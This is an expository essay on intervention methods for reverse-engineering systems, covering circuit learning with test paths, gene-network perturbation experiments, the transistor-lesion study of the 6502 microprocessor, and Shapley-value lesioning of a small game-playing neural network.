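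1. The learner looks for the wires that feed z. If u and v are both fixed, nothing done to any other wire changes the output, and no other pair among the 21 possible pairs has this property. Trying all four settings of u and v gives 0, 1, 1, 1, so z is an OR gate.
2. To see u, the learner holds v at 0. An OR gate with one input at 0 passes on the other, so the output now equals u. The same kind of search with v held shows that w and c feed u, and that u is 1 only when both are.
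3. To see w, the learner holds v at 0 and c at 1. The value of w now passes through both gates unchanged. Setting a and b in all four ways gives 0, 1, 1, 0, which is w's rule.

The route from w through u to z is the test path, and c and v are its side wires. If the learner sets c to 0 or v to 1, changing w no longer affects z. If the learner removed w and let the inputs determine c and v, the removal would have an effect only when c and d were both 1 and exactly one of a and b was 1. In *Learning Acyclic Probabilistic Circuits Using Test Paths*, Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues compare a test path to a microscope for looking at the effects of putting different values on one wire.

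In a circuit whose gates follow fixed rules, if any experiment can distinguish two values of w, some test path can too, even when the effect of w travels along several routes at once. Suppose an experiment gives a different output when w changes. The learner can fix more wires, one at a time, as long as the output still differs. When the learner can't fix another wire without losing the difference, the wires that are still free form a single chain from w to the output, which is a test path.

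This argument breaks down when gates behave randomly. Suppose a wire carries two bits. The first is a coin toss, and the second matches it if w is 0 and differs from it if w is 1. Separate wires carry the two bits onwards, and the last gate outputs 1 if they differ, so the output always equals w. But a test path along either wire holds the other one fixed, and then the output is a coin toss whatever w is. Angluin and colleagues proved that test paths can fail completely in this way once a wire can carry more than two values. With only two values, the effect along a single path can weaken but doesn't vanish. Their remedy is an experiment in which the learner makes a wire swap one value for another according to a rule, instead of fixing it at a constant.

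### What it costs

The limits on depth and on inputs per gate come from counting. A two-valued gate with k inputs has a truth table of 2ᵏ rows. With 30 inputs, the table has more than a billion rows. If the gate outputs 1 for only one row, the learner may have to try nearly all of them to find it.

A path through d gates with k inputs each can have d × (k − 1) side wires. The 2006 method relied on trying all their settings, and the number of settings grows exponentially with depth. For two-input gates and binary wires, a path can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings at a depth of 10 and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ at a depth of 100. A shallow circuit can have just as many if each wire can carry many values, as with a depth of 10 and 1,024 possible values per wire.

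The 2008 paper avoids this for many circuits, whatever their depth, by working backwards from the output, as in the example, and reusing the side-wire settings found on the way. The number of experiments it guarantees will be enough is proportional to n²ᵏ⁺¹ × s²ᵏ⁺², where n is the number of wires, k is the number of inputs per gate and s is the number of values a wire can carry. With 100 wires, two-input gates and two values, the formula gives 6.4 × 10¹¹. That is tiny compared with the 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible experiments on 100 wires (each one fixed at 0, fixed at 1 or left free), but far more than any laboratory could run. "Efficient" here means that the number of experiments doesn't grow exponentially with the number of wires. The formula is an upper limit, and a real search could stop much earlier.

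Angluin and colleagues extend the method to wires that carry any number between 0 and 1. In one example, two wires that normally carry 0.64 and 0.92 feed a gate that multiplies them. Forcing the 0.92 down to 0.2 changes the output from 0.5888 to 0.128. The learner rounds all values to a grid and treats the circuit as one whose wires take only those values. But rounding errors can grow at every gate, so the grid has to be very fine. By their formula, if each gate can at most double an error, a circuit of depth 10 needs about 6 billion grid points for a final accuracy of 0.01.

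### What forcing leaves undecided

Two circuits with the same wires are behaviourally equivalent if every experiment of this kind gives the same output in both. The learner's methods are guaranteed to find a circuit that is behaviourally equivalent to the hidden one, but it may not be the same circuit.

One example of the gap is a circuit whose output is a AND w, where w depends on b and possibly on a. The rule for w might be a copy of b, a AND b, or (NOT a) OR b. When the learner forces w to some value, the rule for w has no effect. When the learner leaves w free and sets a to 0, the output is 0 under all three rules. When w is free and a is 1, all three rules give w the value of b. The learner therefore cannot tell the rules apart by observing only the output, even if it can force every wire in the circuit.

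The three circuits differ even in their wiring, since a feeds w in two of them but not in the third. The learner can still establish that b feeds w, and that a and w both feed the last gate, because every equivalent circuit must include those connections. The 2006 paper includes a more awkward case, in which three equivalent circuits have different wiring and no circuit built only from the connections they share would behave correctly.

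If the aim is to predict the output under any forcing, the difference doesn't matter. It does matter to someone who wants to know w's role, which includes what w takes in, or who wants to connect w to something else. A probe on w answers the question in two readings. With a at 0 and b at 1, w is 0 only if its rule is a AND b. With both inputs at 0, it is 1 only if its rule is (NOT a) OR b. (Researchers have run into the same kind of ambiguity in small trained networks, where several different explanations can pass every test.)

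### Why shortcuts make learning hard

When a feeds w in this circuit, it reaches the output both through w and directly. A direct connection from one wire to another that it also reaches by a longer route is called a shortcut. To see w at the output, the learner has to hold a at 1, because a is the other input of the last gate. But a is also an input of w, so the learner sees w's rule only for the case where a is 1. This can't happen in a circuit without shortcuts, because the side wires of a test path for w are never inputs of w.

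Angluin and colleagues measure the problem by shortcut width, the number of wires that feed into a given wire, directly or indirectly, and also feed directly into a wire downstream of it. The number of experiments guaranteed to be enough grows as a power of the number of wires, and the exponent rises with the shortcut width. They argue that the task is probably infeasible with unlimited shortcuts and many values per wire.

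Their proof encodes a well-known hard problem as a circuit. The problem is to decide whether a large group of people includes, say, ten who all know one another. The circuit has ten wires whose values are people's names, and a chain of 45 gates, one for each pair of these wires. A signal starts at one end of the chain, and each gate passes it on only if the two people named on its pair of wires know each other. The signal reaches the output only if all ten people know one another.

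To learn the starting signal, the learner has to set the ten wires to ten mutual acquaintances. Forcing a value in the middle of the chain doesn't help, because it overwrites the signal. With 1,000 people there are about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten, and no known method stays efficient as the size of the wanted group grows. Each of the ten wires feeds nine gates at different points along the chain, which creates the shortcuts. Like the cryptographic results, this concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that every circuit with many shortcuts is hard.

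The difficulty goes away if someone checks the learner's proposed circuit and, when it is wrong, supplies an experiment in which it gives the wrong output. With that help, the learner can efficiently recover an equivalent circuit of any depth, with any shortcuts, as long as each gate has few inputs. For the circuit of acquaintances, though, that experiment would have to contain the ten people, so the helper would already have done the hard part of finding them.

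The learner can trace a failed prediction to a particular gate. It repeats the failed experiment, each time forcing one more wire to the value that the proposed circuit predicts for it. If the output changes, that wire's predicted value was wrong. The learner then works back through that wire's inputs until it reaches a gate that gives the wrong value even when all its inputs are held at known values. This requires forcing few additional wires, which Angluin and colleagues consider important for gene experiments, where each further intervention is a burden.

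This theory wasn't written about language models, but its definition of a shortcut fits them closely. Because all the components share one running sum, an early one can affect a late one directly as well as through nearly everything in between. A component halfway through the model therefore has a shortcut width of roughly half the model. The hardness results don't carry over directly, because researchers can read every value inside a language model. But side wires are still a problem, because holding the rest of the model fixed to isolate one route can also fix part of what the component normally works on.

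### When every wire is visible

Biologists who study gene networks sometimes have more access than Angluin's learner, because they can measure the activity of many genes at once. In a simplified model, each gene is either on or off, depending on the state of certain other genes. Lecture notes from Tel Aviv University describe the two available interventions, which are disrupting a gene to force it off and overexpressing it to force it on. Akutsu and colleagues worked out how many of these experiments it takes to identify a network in *Identification of genetic networks by strategic gene disruptions and gene overexpressions* (2003), and Ideker and colleagues studied a similar model in 2000. In both models, the experimenter sees the state of every gene after each experiment. Angluin and colleagues describe the results as favourable for networks in which each gene has few inputs or follows a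 restricted kind of rule.

Without such limits, identifying a network can take a very large number of experiments even when every gene's state is visible. Peer (2001), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on the Number of Experiments*, states that a network of n genes can require at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ experiments, and that n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ always suffice. So many can be needed because a gene, like a gate with many inputs, might depend on all the others and switch on for just one combination of their states. The other n − 1 genes have 2ⁿ⁻¹ combinations, which is more than 500 million for 30 genes.

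If each gene has only a few inputs, few experiments are needed. *Identification of genetic networks from a small number of gene expression patterns* (1999) proves that when the number of inputs per gene is limited, a small number of observed before-and-after states is enough, without forcing any gene's state. Peer also reports a simulation in which a program chose each perturbation based on earlier results. With two inputs per gene and 50 simulated networks of each size, the average number of perturbations grew roughly as the logarithm of the number of genes.

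A rough calculation shows why it helps to see every gate's output. *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (2025) introduces a benchmark in which language models have to work out hidden systems, including logic circuits. For a circuit with eight gates, each query returns all eight outputs, which gives at most 8 bits of information. If there are about 10¹² possible circuits, picking out the right one takes about 40 bits, so the model needs at least 5 queries. A learner who saw only the final gate's output would get at most 1 bit per query and need at least 40 queries. The paper estimates that 5 or 6 queries are about enough for its easy circuits, and 8 to 14 for deeper ones with ten inputs.

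Real gene experiments are much further from this ideal. Wang and Wang (2021), in *Inference on the structure of gene regulatory networks*, sort the available types of data into 20 combinations. They consider gene activity more informative than a single trait such as growth rate, and intervention more informative than observation alone. But they add that the more informative experiments are generally harder, more expensive and less accurate, and that every inference method needs assumptions that are more or less unrealistic in biology.

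Danks, Glymour and Spirtes, in *The Computational and Experimental Complexity of Gene Perturbations for Regulatory Network Search*, are the most pessimistic. They note that experimenters can suppress or overexpress a gene but can't hold it at a chosen level, or even at its normal level while they disturb other genes. They calculate that nine genes would take 472,392 experiments in the worst case. That case is a network in which no gene affects any other, because an experimenter can confirm a connection with one good result but has to try every combination to rule one out.

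They also give a small example of how measurement error limits what can be inferred. Two genes jointly control a third. Deleting one of them raises the third gene's activity slightly, and deleting the other lowers it slightly. The measurements can't distinguish either result from the normal level, but they can distinguish the two results from each other. We can therefore conclude only that at least one of the two genes affects the third.

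Danks and colleagues then applied their method to published results from ten experiments on nine yeast genes. There are about 5 × 10²¹ ways to draw arrows between nine genes, and at least 10¹⁸ of them were consistent with the data. That figure depends on their rule for excluding an arrow, which requires that every combination of interventions has failed to show an effect. The more hopeful results instead assume from the start that each gene has few inputs. If that assumption is right for yeast, far fewer networks remain, but perturbation data alone can't establish it. Danks and colleagues concluded that perturbing genes is a useful way to confirm a network found by other means, but not a feasible way to find one.

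## The 6502 microprocessor: removing every transistor in turn

A small team of engineers designed the 6502 microprocessor by hand in the 1970s. It or a close relative ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari Video Game System. Engineers understand the chip at every level, from the layout of the silicon to the programs it runs, so they can check any guess about what a part does. It has 3,510 switching transistors, few enough for an ordinary computer to simulate them all.

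Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the 6502 as if it were an unknown brain. They thought Lazebnik's radio was too simple to stand in for a nervous system. Brown (2014) had already imagined a similar study in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, in which a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out the few with a faulty picture, and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. She correctly concludes that the picture needs the video card, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

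### From a transistor to an adder

Jonas and Kording first described what a satisfying answer would look like. A processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. One of these parts, the arithmetic unit, contains an adder. The adder is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Each transistor in the 6502 is a switch with three terminals. When the voltage on the control terminal is high, current can pass between the other two. To make a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, a designer puts two of these switches one after the other between the output wire and ground. A "pull-up", a transistor that acts as a resistor, holds the output high until both switches close and connect it to ground. Putting the two switches side by side makes a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when both inputs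 are 0, because either switch can connect the output to ground.

The chip works with bytes, which are eight-digit binary numbers whose columns are worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. To add two bytes, it combines one digit from each number in each column with a carry from the column below. This produces one digit of the answer and a carry for the column above. A textbook design can do this with nine NAND gates per column, but the 6502 uses a different arrangement of gates.

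Every program that adds numbers on the 6502 uses the same adder. According to *Notes on the Intel 8086 processor's arithmetic-logic unit* (2026), the 6502 has one circuit for addition and another for each logical operation, and a selector passes on the result the instruction calls for. According to NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/6502 datapath*, the arithmetic unit also has an output for calculating memory addresses, so a program can depend on the unit even if its code contains no explicit addition.

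### The removal experiment

Jonas and Kording used three Atari games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". For each run, they disabled one transistor in the simulation, started a game and checked whether the system drew the first frame. Testing every transistor with every game takes 10,530 runs. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and didn't include the hardware for a player's controls.

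"Disabled" here means that they forced the transistor's input high, so the transistor stayed on. With one transistor stuck on, a NAND gate outputs the opposite of its other input, while a NOR gate always outputs 0. With one stuck off, the NAND gate would always output 1, and the NOR gate would output the opposite of its other input. As with the two wires in the sealed box, the choice of value determines what the experimenter can see.

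| Games that failed to start | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
| One | 186 | 5% |
| Two | 200 | 6% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

Removing any one of 186 transistors stopped exactly one game, and for some of them that game was Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording jokingly suggest that these might be "Donkey Kong transistors", then call the finding "grossly misleading".

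The textbook adder shows how such a transistor could arise. Suppose the stuck switch is in the column worth 64, in the gate that combines the incoming carry with the column's two digits. When exactly one of those digits is 1 and no carry comes in, the column should write 1 and carry nothing, but it writes 0 and carries 1, as if 1 + 0 were 2. It handles the other six combinations of digits and carry correctly. The chip therefore calculates 5 + 3 = 8 and 64 + 64 = 128 correctly but gets 132 for 65 + 3.

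If Donkey Kong depends on an addition like 65 + 3 before its first frame, it will fail to start with the transistor removed. If the other two games don't, they will start as usual. The experimenter then records a transistor that only Donkey Kong needs, although it does the same job in the same column for every program. It seems specialised because of the numbers these three programs add as they start. Jonas and Kording doubt that results like this would carry over to other games.

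The same caution applies to the 1,565 transistors whose removal had no effect. For instance, the 6502 can do arithmetic on decimal digits, and a transistor that serves only this function would seem useless if none of the games did any such arithmetic before drawing its first frame.

### What the other methods found

Jonas and Kording also had the chip's complete wiring diagram and a record of every transistor's activity, far more than anyone has for a brain. They tried several standard analyses on this data, and none identified the adder either.

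To analyse the wiring, they used a program from their earlier paper *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2015). The program sorts parts into types by what they connect to and how far apart the connected parts are. On 950 cells from a mouse's retina, it produced groups close to the broad types that anatomists recognise. They then ran it on the part of the 6502 that holds three one-byte registers. One group contained "clocked" transistors, which hold data. Two groups mostly worked as inverters, or NOT gates, and another controlled whether the registers read from or wrote to a shared set of wires.

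These groups reflect real differences in the circuit, but Jonas and Kording used the chip's schematics to identify them. All the transistors are physically alike, so the program grouped those with similar positions in the wiring. Someone unfamiliar with registers would not have been able to name the groups.

Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as the equivalent of a nerve cell firing. Neuroscientists often plot how a cell's firing rate changes with some feature of what an animal sees, and call this relationship the cell's tuning. Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's rate against the brightness of the last pixel on the screen and found a few with strong tuning. None of the five examples they show is directly involved in setting the brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. *Quantifying the role of neurons for behavior is a mediation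 question* (2019) makes the general point that tuning curves "by themselves can never produce an understanding".

Analyzing many transistors together gave results that resembled brain data but did not explain the chip. In a sample of 64 transistors, most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent poorly predicted how many would switch on together. Researchers have found the same combination in nerve cells and often hope to learn from it how the cells interact. Average activity over patches of the chip showed rhythms that differed from patch to patch, much like recordings from brain regions, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation.

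Jonas and Kording then tested whether one patch's past activity helped to predict another's future activity, a method called Granger causality. It correctly found some influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, the register that holds the results of arithmetic. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it found communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Jonas and Kording could tell which results were correct because they had the chip's design, but a physiologist with the same output from a brain could not.

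Jonas and Kording's last analysis summarised the activity of all 3,510 transistors as six underlying signals. Two matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and a third matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The clock and the read-write signal are real and important, but the analysis didn't show what either was for. The two researchers recognised them by comparing the six signals with 25 whose purpose they already knew.

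Jonas and Kording recorded whatever the chip did as a game started up, whereas a radio repairer traces a known input signal through the circuit. They also looked at how often transistors switched, not at what the values on a group of wires stood for. Someone could have found an adder in the recordings by checking whether the number on one set of eight wires was always the sum of the numbers on two other sets, but they would first have to suspect that the chip adds. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders had they known that microprocessors contain them.

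### How people worked out the chip

The original paper drawings of the 6502 are long gone, according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*. James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, recovered the circuit from the chip itself. They photographed its surface through a microscope, stripped the chip down to the bottom layer, photographed that layer and lined up the two images. Then they traced the shapes of the conducting regions in each layer.

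Simple geometric rules turn these shapes into a wiring diagram. Wherever a strip of polysilicon crosses a conducting region of the silicon with only thin insulation between them, there is a transistor, and the polysilicon is its control terminal. A computer can apply these rules to the whole chip and list every transistor with its connections. James and colleagues made 8 errors in more than 20,000 components, and they caught each one as they worked. The photographs didn't show which transistors were pull-ups, so the team inferred the 1,018 pull-ups from their positions in the circuit.

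Every transistor follows the same known rule, so the list was enough to simulate the chip without knowing what any particular transistor was for. The simulation ran real programs correctly. Jonas and Kording used this simulation, so they started with an accurate working copy of the chip they were trying to understand.

The remaining work was to recognise which circuits the transistors formed. Ken Shirriff, who writes about old chips, works through one example on the silicon in *The 6502 microprocessor chip* (2013). The decoder fills about the top fifth of the chip, with more decoding logic below it. The registers and the arithmetic unit are in the bottom half, where each of the eight bits of a byte has its own horizontal strip. Shirriff examines a few transistors in the strip for the highest bit.

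Two switches in series with a pull-up form a NAND gate, and two side by side form a NOR gate. Both take the top digits of the two numbers that the chip is adding, A7 and B7. Seven more transistors, including pull-ups, combine these gates' outputs with C6, the carry into the top column. After some simplification, the wiring gives this formula for the circuit's result:

V = (A7 and B7 are both 0, and C6 is 1) or (A7 and B7 are both 1, and C6 is 0)

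The formula follows from the wiring, and someone who knows how processors handle negative numbers can explain it. A byte that stands for a signed number can hold only values from −128 to 127, and a top digit of 1 means the number is negative. If a program adds 80 and 80, the true answer is 160, but the chip's answer has a top digit of 1 and reads as −96. Both numbers had a top digit of 0 and a carry came into the top column, so V is 1. The circuit signals to the program that a signed addition has gone out of range, and programmers call its output the overflow flag.

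In a comment under Hackaday's *how 6502 overflow works* (2013), Shirriff explains that he worked out the gate-level circuit from existing schematics, then matched the gates to transistors, many of which had already been labelled by the people who recovered the chip's circuitry. He calls the matching "straightforward but a bit tedious". NESdev Wiki's *Visual6502wiki/Incrementers and adders* can similarly help readers find the adder, because it describes the three usual ways to build one in small chips of this kind.

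The wiring diagram and the known behaviour of a transistor are enough to work out what each group of transistors calculates. Naming the group and explaining why the chip needs that calculation also require knowledge of how people design computers. Researchers who map a brain's connections have less information of both kinds. Jonas and Kording note that such maps don't yet record what each neuron does with its inputs, and there is no textbook of the brain's standard circuits.

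### Objections and replies

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT, some people told him they had had the same idea ten years earlier, and others said he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016).

One weakness is the pass-or-fail test. Each game either starts or doesn't, so three games allow only eight possible results for a transistor, and 89 per cent of the 3,510 transistors fell into just two of them. The simulation also gave the voltage on every wire, so Jonas and Kording could have recorded where each removal first changed something. That would have shown far more about each transistor than whether a game reached its first frame.

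Jonas and Kording accept a related criticism, that their programs did too many things at once. They write that removal could have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation, or if they had controlled exactly which instructions it was running. With the faulty adder, for example, an experimenter who could choose any two bytes to add would find that every wrong answer was too large by exactly 64, which would identify the faulty column. But supplying known inputs and checking the outputs against known sums is much closer to a repairer's method than to the original experiment. Jonas and Kording add that finding a task that uses only one function of a brain is extremely difficult, or impossible.

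Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, agrees that removing transistors across the whole chip wouldn't show how it works. He proposes instead setting the voltages on one transistor and reading the result, which would quickly show what a transistor does. The same could then be done with a handful of transistors, which would turn out to be gates, and then with larger modules. Combined with the wiring diagram, he thinks, this would lead to the engineer's description of the chip. This is plausible for a chip, and it resembles how Angluin's learner works out a hidden circuit gate by gate. Benster's doubt is about the brain, where nobody knows what the modules are or whether there are distinct levels at all.

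Other critics think the chip is the wrong comparison. Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, called it "provocative, but misleading" in Science News. He pointed out that brains vary in their responses, rewire themselves as they learn and have several circuits that can take over when one fails. Jonas and Kording grant that brains and processors are very different, but reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. This is a good answer on redundancy, since a brain with spare circuits would hide the effects of removal even more than the chip does.

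Sejnowski's point about software is harder to dismiss. Donkey Kong is a program on a cartridge, so nothing in the processor could have been made for it. In a brain, as he puts it, "the software is the hardware", and some neurons could be specialised for a particular task. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, develops this objection. Engineers design each layer of a computer, from transistors to games, so that it doesn't depend on how the others work inside. Learning adjusts a brain or an artificial neural network gradually as a whole, which may tie the inner parts more closely to the outside world. The essay mentions neurons that respond to Jennifer Aniston and language-model units that researchers can turn up to steer the output predictably. Its author accepts that neither fully explains the mechanism. The chip experiments therefore show that standard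 methods can mislead, but not how often they do so in brains or trained networks.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Science News that the paper put into words what most thoughtful people in the field already believed. Jonas objects to collecting large amounts of data without theories that the data could refute, but he doesn't claim that such experiments are useless.

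### Later attempts

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, argued from the chip result that parts should be removed in many combinations rather than one at a time. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* (2021) took up Jonas and Kording's challenge with engineering methods, using the circuit of fewer than a hundred neurons that tracks a fruit fly's heading. The study derived the circuit's layout from its connections, then used a computer to search for connection strengths that would make it work as a ring attractor, a loop in which a patch of activity moves round like a compass needle. The researcher already had a design in mind, as someone looking for an adder in the chip would. The result shows that the wiring could work this way, but not that it does.

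In 2026, researchers began testing whether AI agents can understand hardware they didn't design. *HWRE-Bench* (2026) notes that extracting a list of gates from a chip's layout is now mechanical, and that a correct list reproduces the chip's behaviour step by step. A benchmark that required only a working copy would therefore not test understanding. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) withholds the wiring, so agents must rebuild circuits from experiments on the chip's pins.

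*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) starts from a list of gates with the names removed. Its system, LOCA, cuts the list into pieces, each containing all the logic that determines the next value of one part of the circuit's memory. Language models rewrite the pieces as readable code, and a formal tool either proves that each rewrite matches the gates or returns an input on which they differ. Since a gate-by-gate copy would also pass this test, the researchers measure how much shorter the new description is. The system still worked when they rearranged the gates without changing what the circuit does, but it couldn't recover the original design when they hid what individual cells did. A neuroscientist who has a map of a brain's connections but doesn't know how each neuron responds to its inputs is in roughly the same position.

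## A small game-playing network: removing parts singly and together

The 6502 experiment removed one transistor at a time, so it could not reveal effects that depend on removing two parts together. Fakhar and Hilgetag looked for such effects in a much smaller system, a neural network of 19 neurons and 51 connections that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The player moves a laser cannon along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and tries to dodge their fire.

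An evolutionary program produced the network, starting from 12 input neurons and 6 output neurons with random connections. The program repeatedly kept the best players, combined them and made random changes to their neurons, connections and weights. A separate network condensed each frame of the game into six numbers. The 12 inputs carried the numbers from two frames, because a single frame doesn't show which way a laser beam is moving. Each output neuron stood for one of six actions.

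The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person. Its score fell to 175 when Fakhar and Hilgetag fed it noise in place of the game, and to 129 when they shuffled its weights. It had therefore learned to use what was on the screen, though it still played poorly.

### The puzzle of neuron 0

Fakhar and Hilgetag removed a neuron by cutting all of its connections, then had the damaged network play 512 rounds of 16 games. Input neurons have negative numbers, and removing −1 or −9 did the most harm. Most other removals made little difference, and the network played better without neuron 4 or −5.

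They then cut the connections one at a time. As the first results would suggest, the connections from −1 to 4 and from −9 to 2 mattered. But the most damaging cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself, a loop through which its output at one moment affects its activity at the next. Removing neuron 0 had done little, even though this cut all 11 of its connections, including the loop.

The weights stayed fixed throughout, so the network couldn't have recovered by learning. Cutting one or more of the other ten connections must undo the damage from cutting the loop. Single cuts can't show which, because each leaves the other connections in place.

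Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how closely the neurons' activities rose and fell together, and how much each removal disturbed this pattern. The removals that disturbed it most also tended to lower the score most. This agreement does not independently confirm the single-removal results, because both measures come from removing one part at a time and so miss effects that appear only when a second part is also removed.

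### Sharing out the credit

Removing parts in combinations produces many scores, which an investigator must turn into one figure for each part. Fakhar and Hilgetag did this with the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. Hilgetag and others had proposed it in 2004 for studying nervous systems, and *Neuron Shapley* (2020) applied it to neurons in trained networks.

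The calculation starts with every part removed. The investigator puts the parts back one at a time, in some order, and measures the score after each step. The change in score when a part returns is its contribution in that order. Its Shapley value is the average of its contributions over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of parts, and the sum runs over all n! orders. S is the set of parts restored before part i, and v(S) is the score with only those parts working.

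The man with a belt and braces scores 1 if his trousers stay up and 0 if they fall. With both removed, whichever is put back first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each contributes ½. Removing only one leaves the score at 1, so single removal credits each with 0.

The opposite arrangement is a device that works only when both of its parts are present:

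| | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Score with neither part | 0 | 0 |
| Score with one part | 1 | 0 |
| Score with both parts | 1 | 1 |
| Credit to each part from single removal | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each part | ½ | ½ |

Removing parts one at a time assigns too little credit in the first arrangement and too much in the second, where the two parts receive a combined credit of 2 for a total score of 1. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the score with every part and the score with none. But each part's Shapley value is ½ in both columns, so that value alone doesn't show whether a part is spare or indispensable.

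The value is also attractive as a measure because interchangeable parts get the same value and a part that never changes the score gets zero. A negative value means a part lowers the score on average. Fakhar and Hilgetag divide the intact network's score of 337 among its parts, so a part with a value of 80 would account for just under a quarter of the network's performance.

### How the ranking changed

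An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of intact and missing parts, or 2ᴺ scores for N parts. The 19 neurons have 524,288 combinations, and the 51 connections have about 2.3 × 10¹⁵. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore sampled 1,000 random orders of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which gave about 70,000 combinations in all. The network played 16 games with each combination.

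Neuron 0, which had seemed unimportant, now ranked first. Input −4 received a large negative value, although the neurons that had appeared harmful in the single removals were 4 and −5. Among the connections, the loop on neuron 0 had the highest value, as it had in the single cuts. The connection from −4 to 0 had a large negative value, although cutting it alone had made no particular difference.

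Fakhar and Hilgetag then examined the connections in pairs. They calculated the Shapley value of two connections treated as one part, then subtracted the value each had when the other was missing. A positive result means the pair contributes more than its members do separately. The loop and the connection from −4 to 0 had by far the strongest positive result. Cutting the loop alone ruined the network's play, and cutting the other connection as well restored it.

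They found several more pairs of this kind, but the number is uncertain because they used only 100 random orders for the pairs and chose the cut-off for a strong interaction arbitrarily, as they acknowledge.

### What the wiring explained

The Shapley values identified which parts to examine, and the explanation came from the wiring diagram and the neurons' activity. Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". Input −4 drives it strongly, and its connection back to itself has a negative weight, so when neuron 0 becomes active it reduces its own activity. Neuron 4 stands for one of the actions the network chooses most often, and input −1 is one of its main inputs.

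The output neurons compete to decide the next action, so strong activity in neuron 0 effectively shuts out neuron 4, and vice versa. Inputs −1 and −4 tend to move in opposite directions. With the loop cut, nothing limits the effect of −4 on neuron 0. When −1 fades, neuron 4 fades with it, neuron 0 determines the action, and the cannon stops acting while the aliens keep firing. If −4 no longer feeds neuron 0, the loop has nothing to suppress. Removing neuron 0 cuts both the loop and the connection from −4, which is why it did so little harm.

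To see how this arrangement produces the two rankings, suppose the network scores 340 when it plays normally and 100 when it freezes (these scores are made up and rounded).

| Loop on neuron 0 | Connection from −4 to 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| In place | In place | 340 |
| In place | Cut | 340 |
| Cut | In place | 100 |
| Cut | Cut | 340 |

Removing only the loop lowers the score by 240, and removing only the connection from −4 doesn't change it. The Shapley value instead starts with both cut and averages each part's effect over the two orders of restoring them. Restoring the loop first changes nothing, and restoring it second raises the score from 100 to 340, so its average contribution is 120. Restoring the connection first lowers the score by 240, and restoring it second changes nothing, so its average is −120.

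The interaction between the loop and the connection from −4 is also large and positive. Together they add 0 to the score. The loop adds 0 without the connection, and the connection adds −240 without the loop, so the interaction is 0 − 0 − (−240) = 240. The loop only cancels the harm done by the connection, and the network would play just as well without either. Fakhar and Hilgetag call a positive interaction "net-synergy", although the name suggests two parts cooperating on something useful. They point out that evolution could have dropped the harmful connection but instead added a loop to suppress its effect.

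This account explains the two connections better than it explains why neuron 0 ranks first. Removing the neuron always cuts both connections, so the way they oppose each other can't give it a high value. Its top ranking must come from combinations in which other neurons are also removed.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single removal gave biased results and that Shapley values were more accurate. Which method is better depends on the question. Single removal correctly shows that little happens if the connection from −4 fails. The Shapley value instead measures a part's average effect across networks that are missing, on average, about half of their other parts. Gregory's objection that removal leaves a different system is therefore stronger for the Shapley value.

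Still, the averages drew attention to a connection that single cuts had missed. Fakhar and Hilgetag describe the Shapley value as a first step, because it measures how much a part contributes but not what it computes. A laser trigger and a loop that damps an idle response could have the same value. Fakhar and Hilgetag also advise using single removals, alongside other methods, more to test definite hypotheses than to map functions onto parts.

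### The Sprague effect in animals

Physiologists had already seen a second injury reduce the effects of a first. In 1966 James Sprague reported that cats missing a large area at the back of the cortex on one side no longer responded to things on the opposite side of their view. According to *Effect of Eye Patching in Rehabilitation of Hemispatial Neglect*, the cats partly recovered when Sprague also removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the gaze, on the undamaged side. Cutting the fibres that link the two colliculi also helped. Sprague proposed that the colliculus on the undamaged side had been suppressing the other one.

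Other researchers have since found the Sprague effect in rats, and in cats whichever injury came first. It is rare in people, but *Paradoxical lesions, plasticity and active inference* (Sajid, Parr and colleagues, 2020) cites a patient who ignored things on the left after damage to the right parietal lobe. Later damage to an area in the left frontal lobe reversed the problem.

According to Sajid and colleagues, the second injury may remove inhibition, as Sprague thought, or make the surrounding tissue more able to relearn. They simulated the second possibility with a model that repeats spoken words. Damage to the connections between the model's regions reduced its accuracy from 95 to 62 per cent. Mild further damage, to connections within a region, raised accuracy to 84.5 per cent because the model relearned more, while severe further damage lowered it to 34 per cent.

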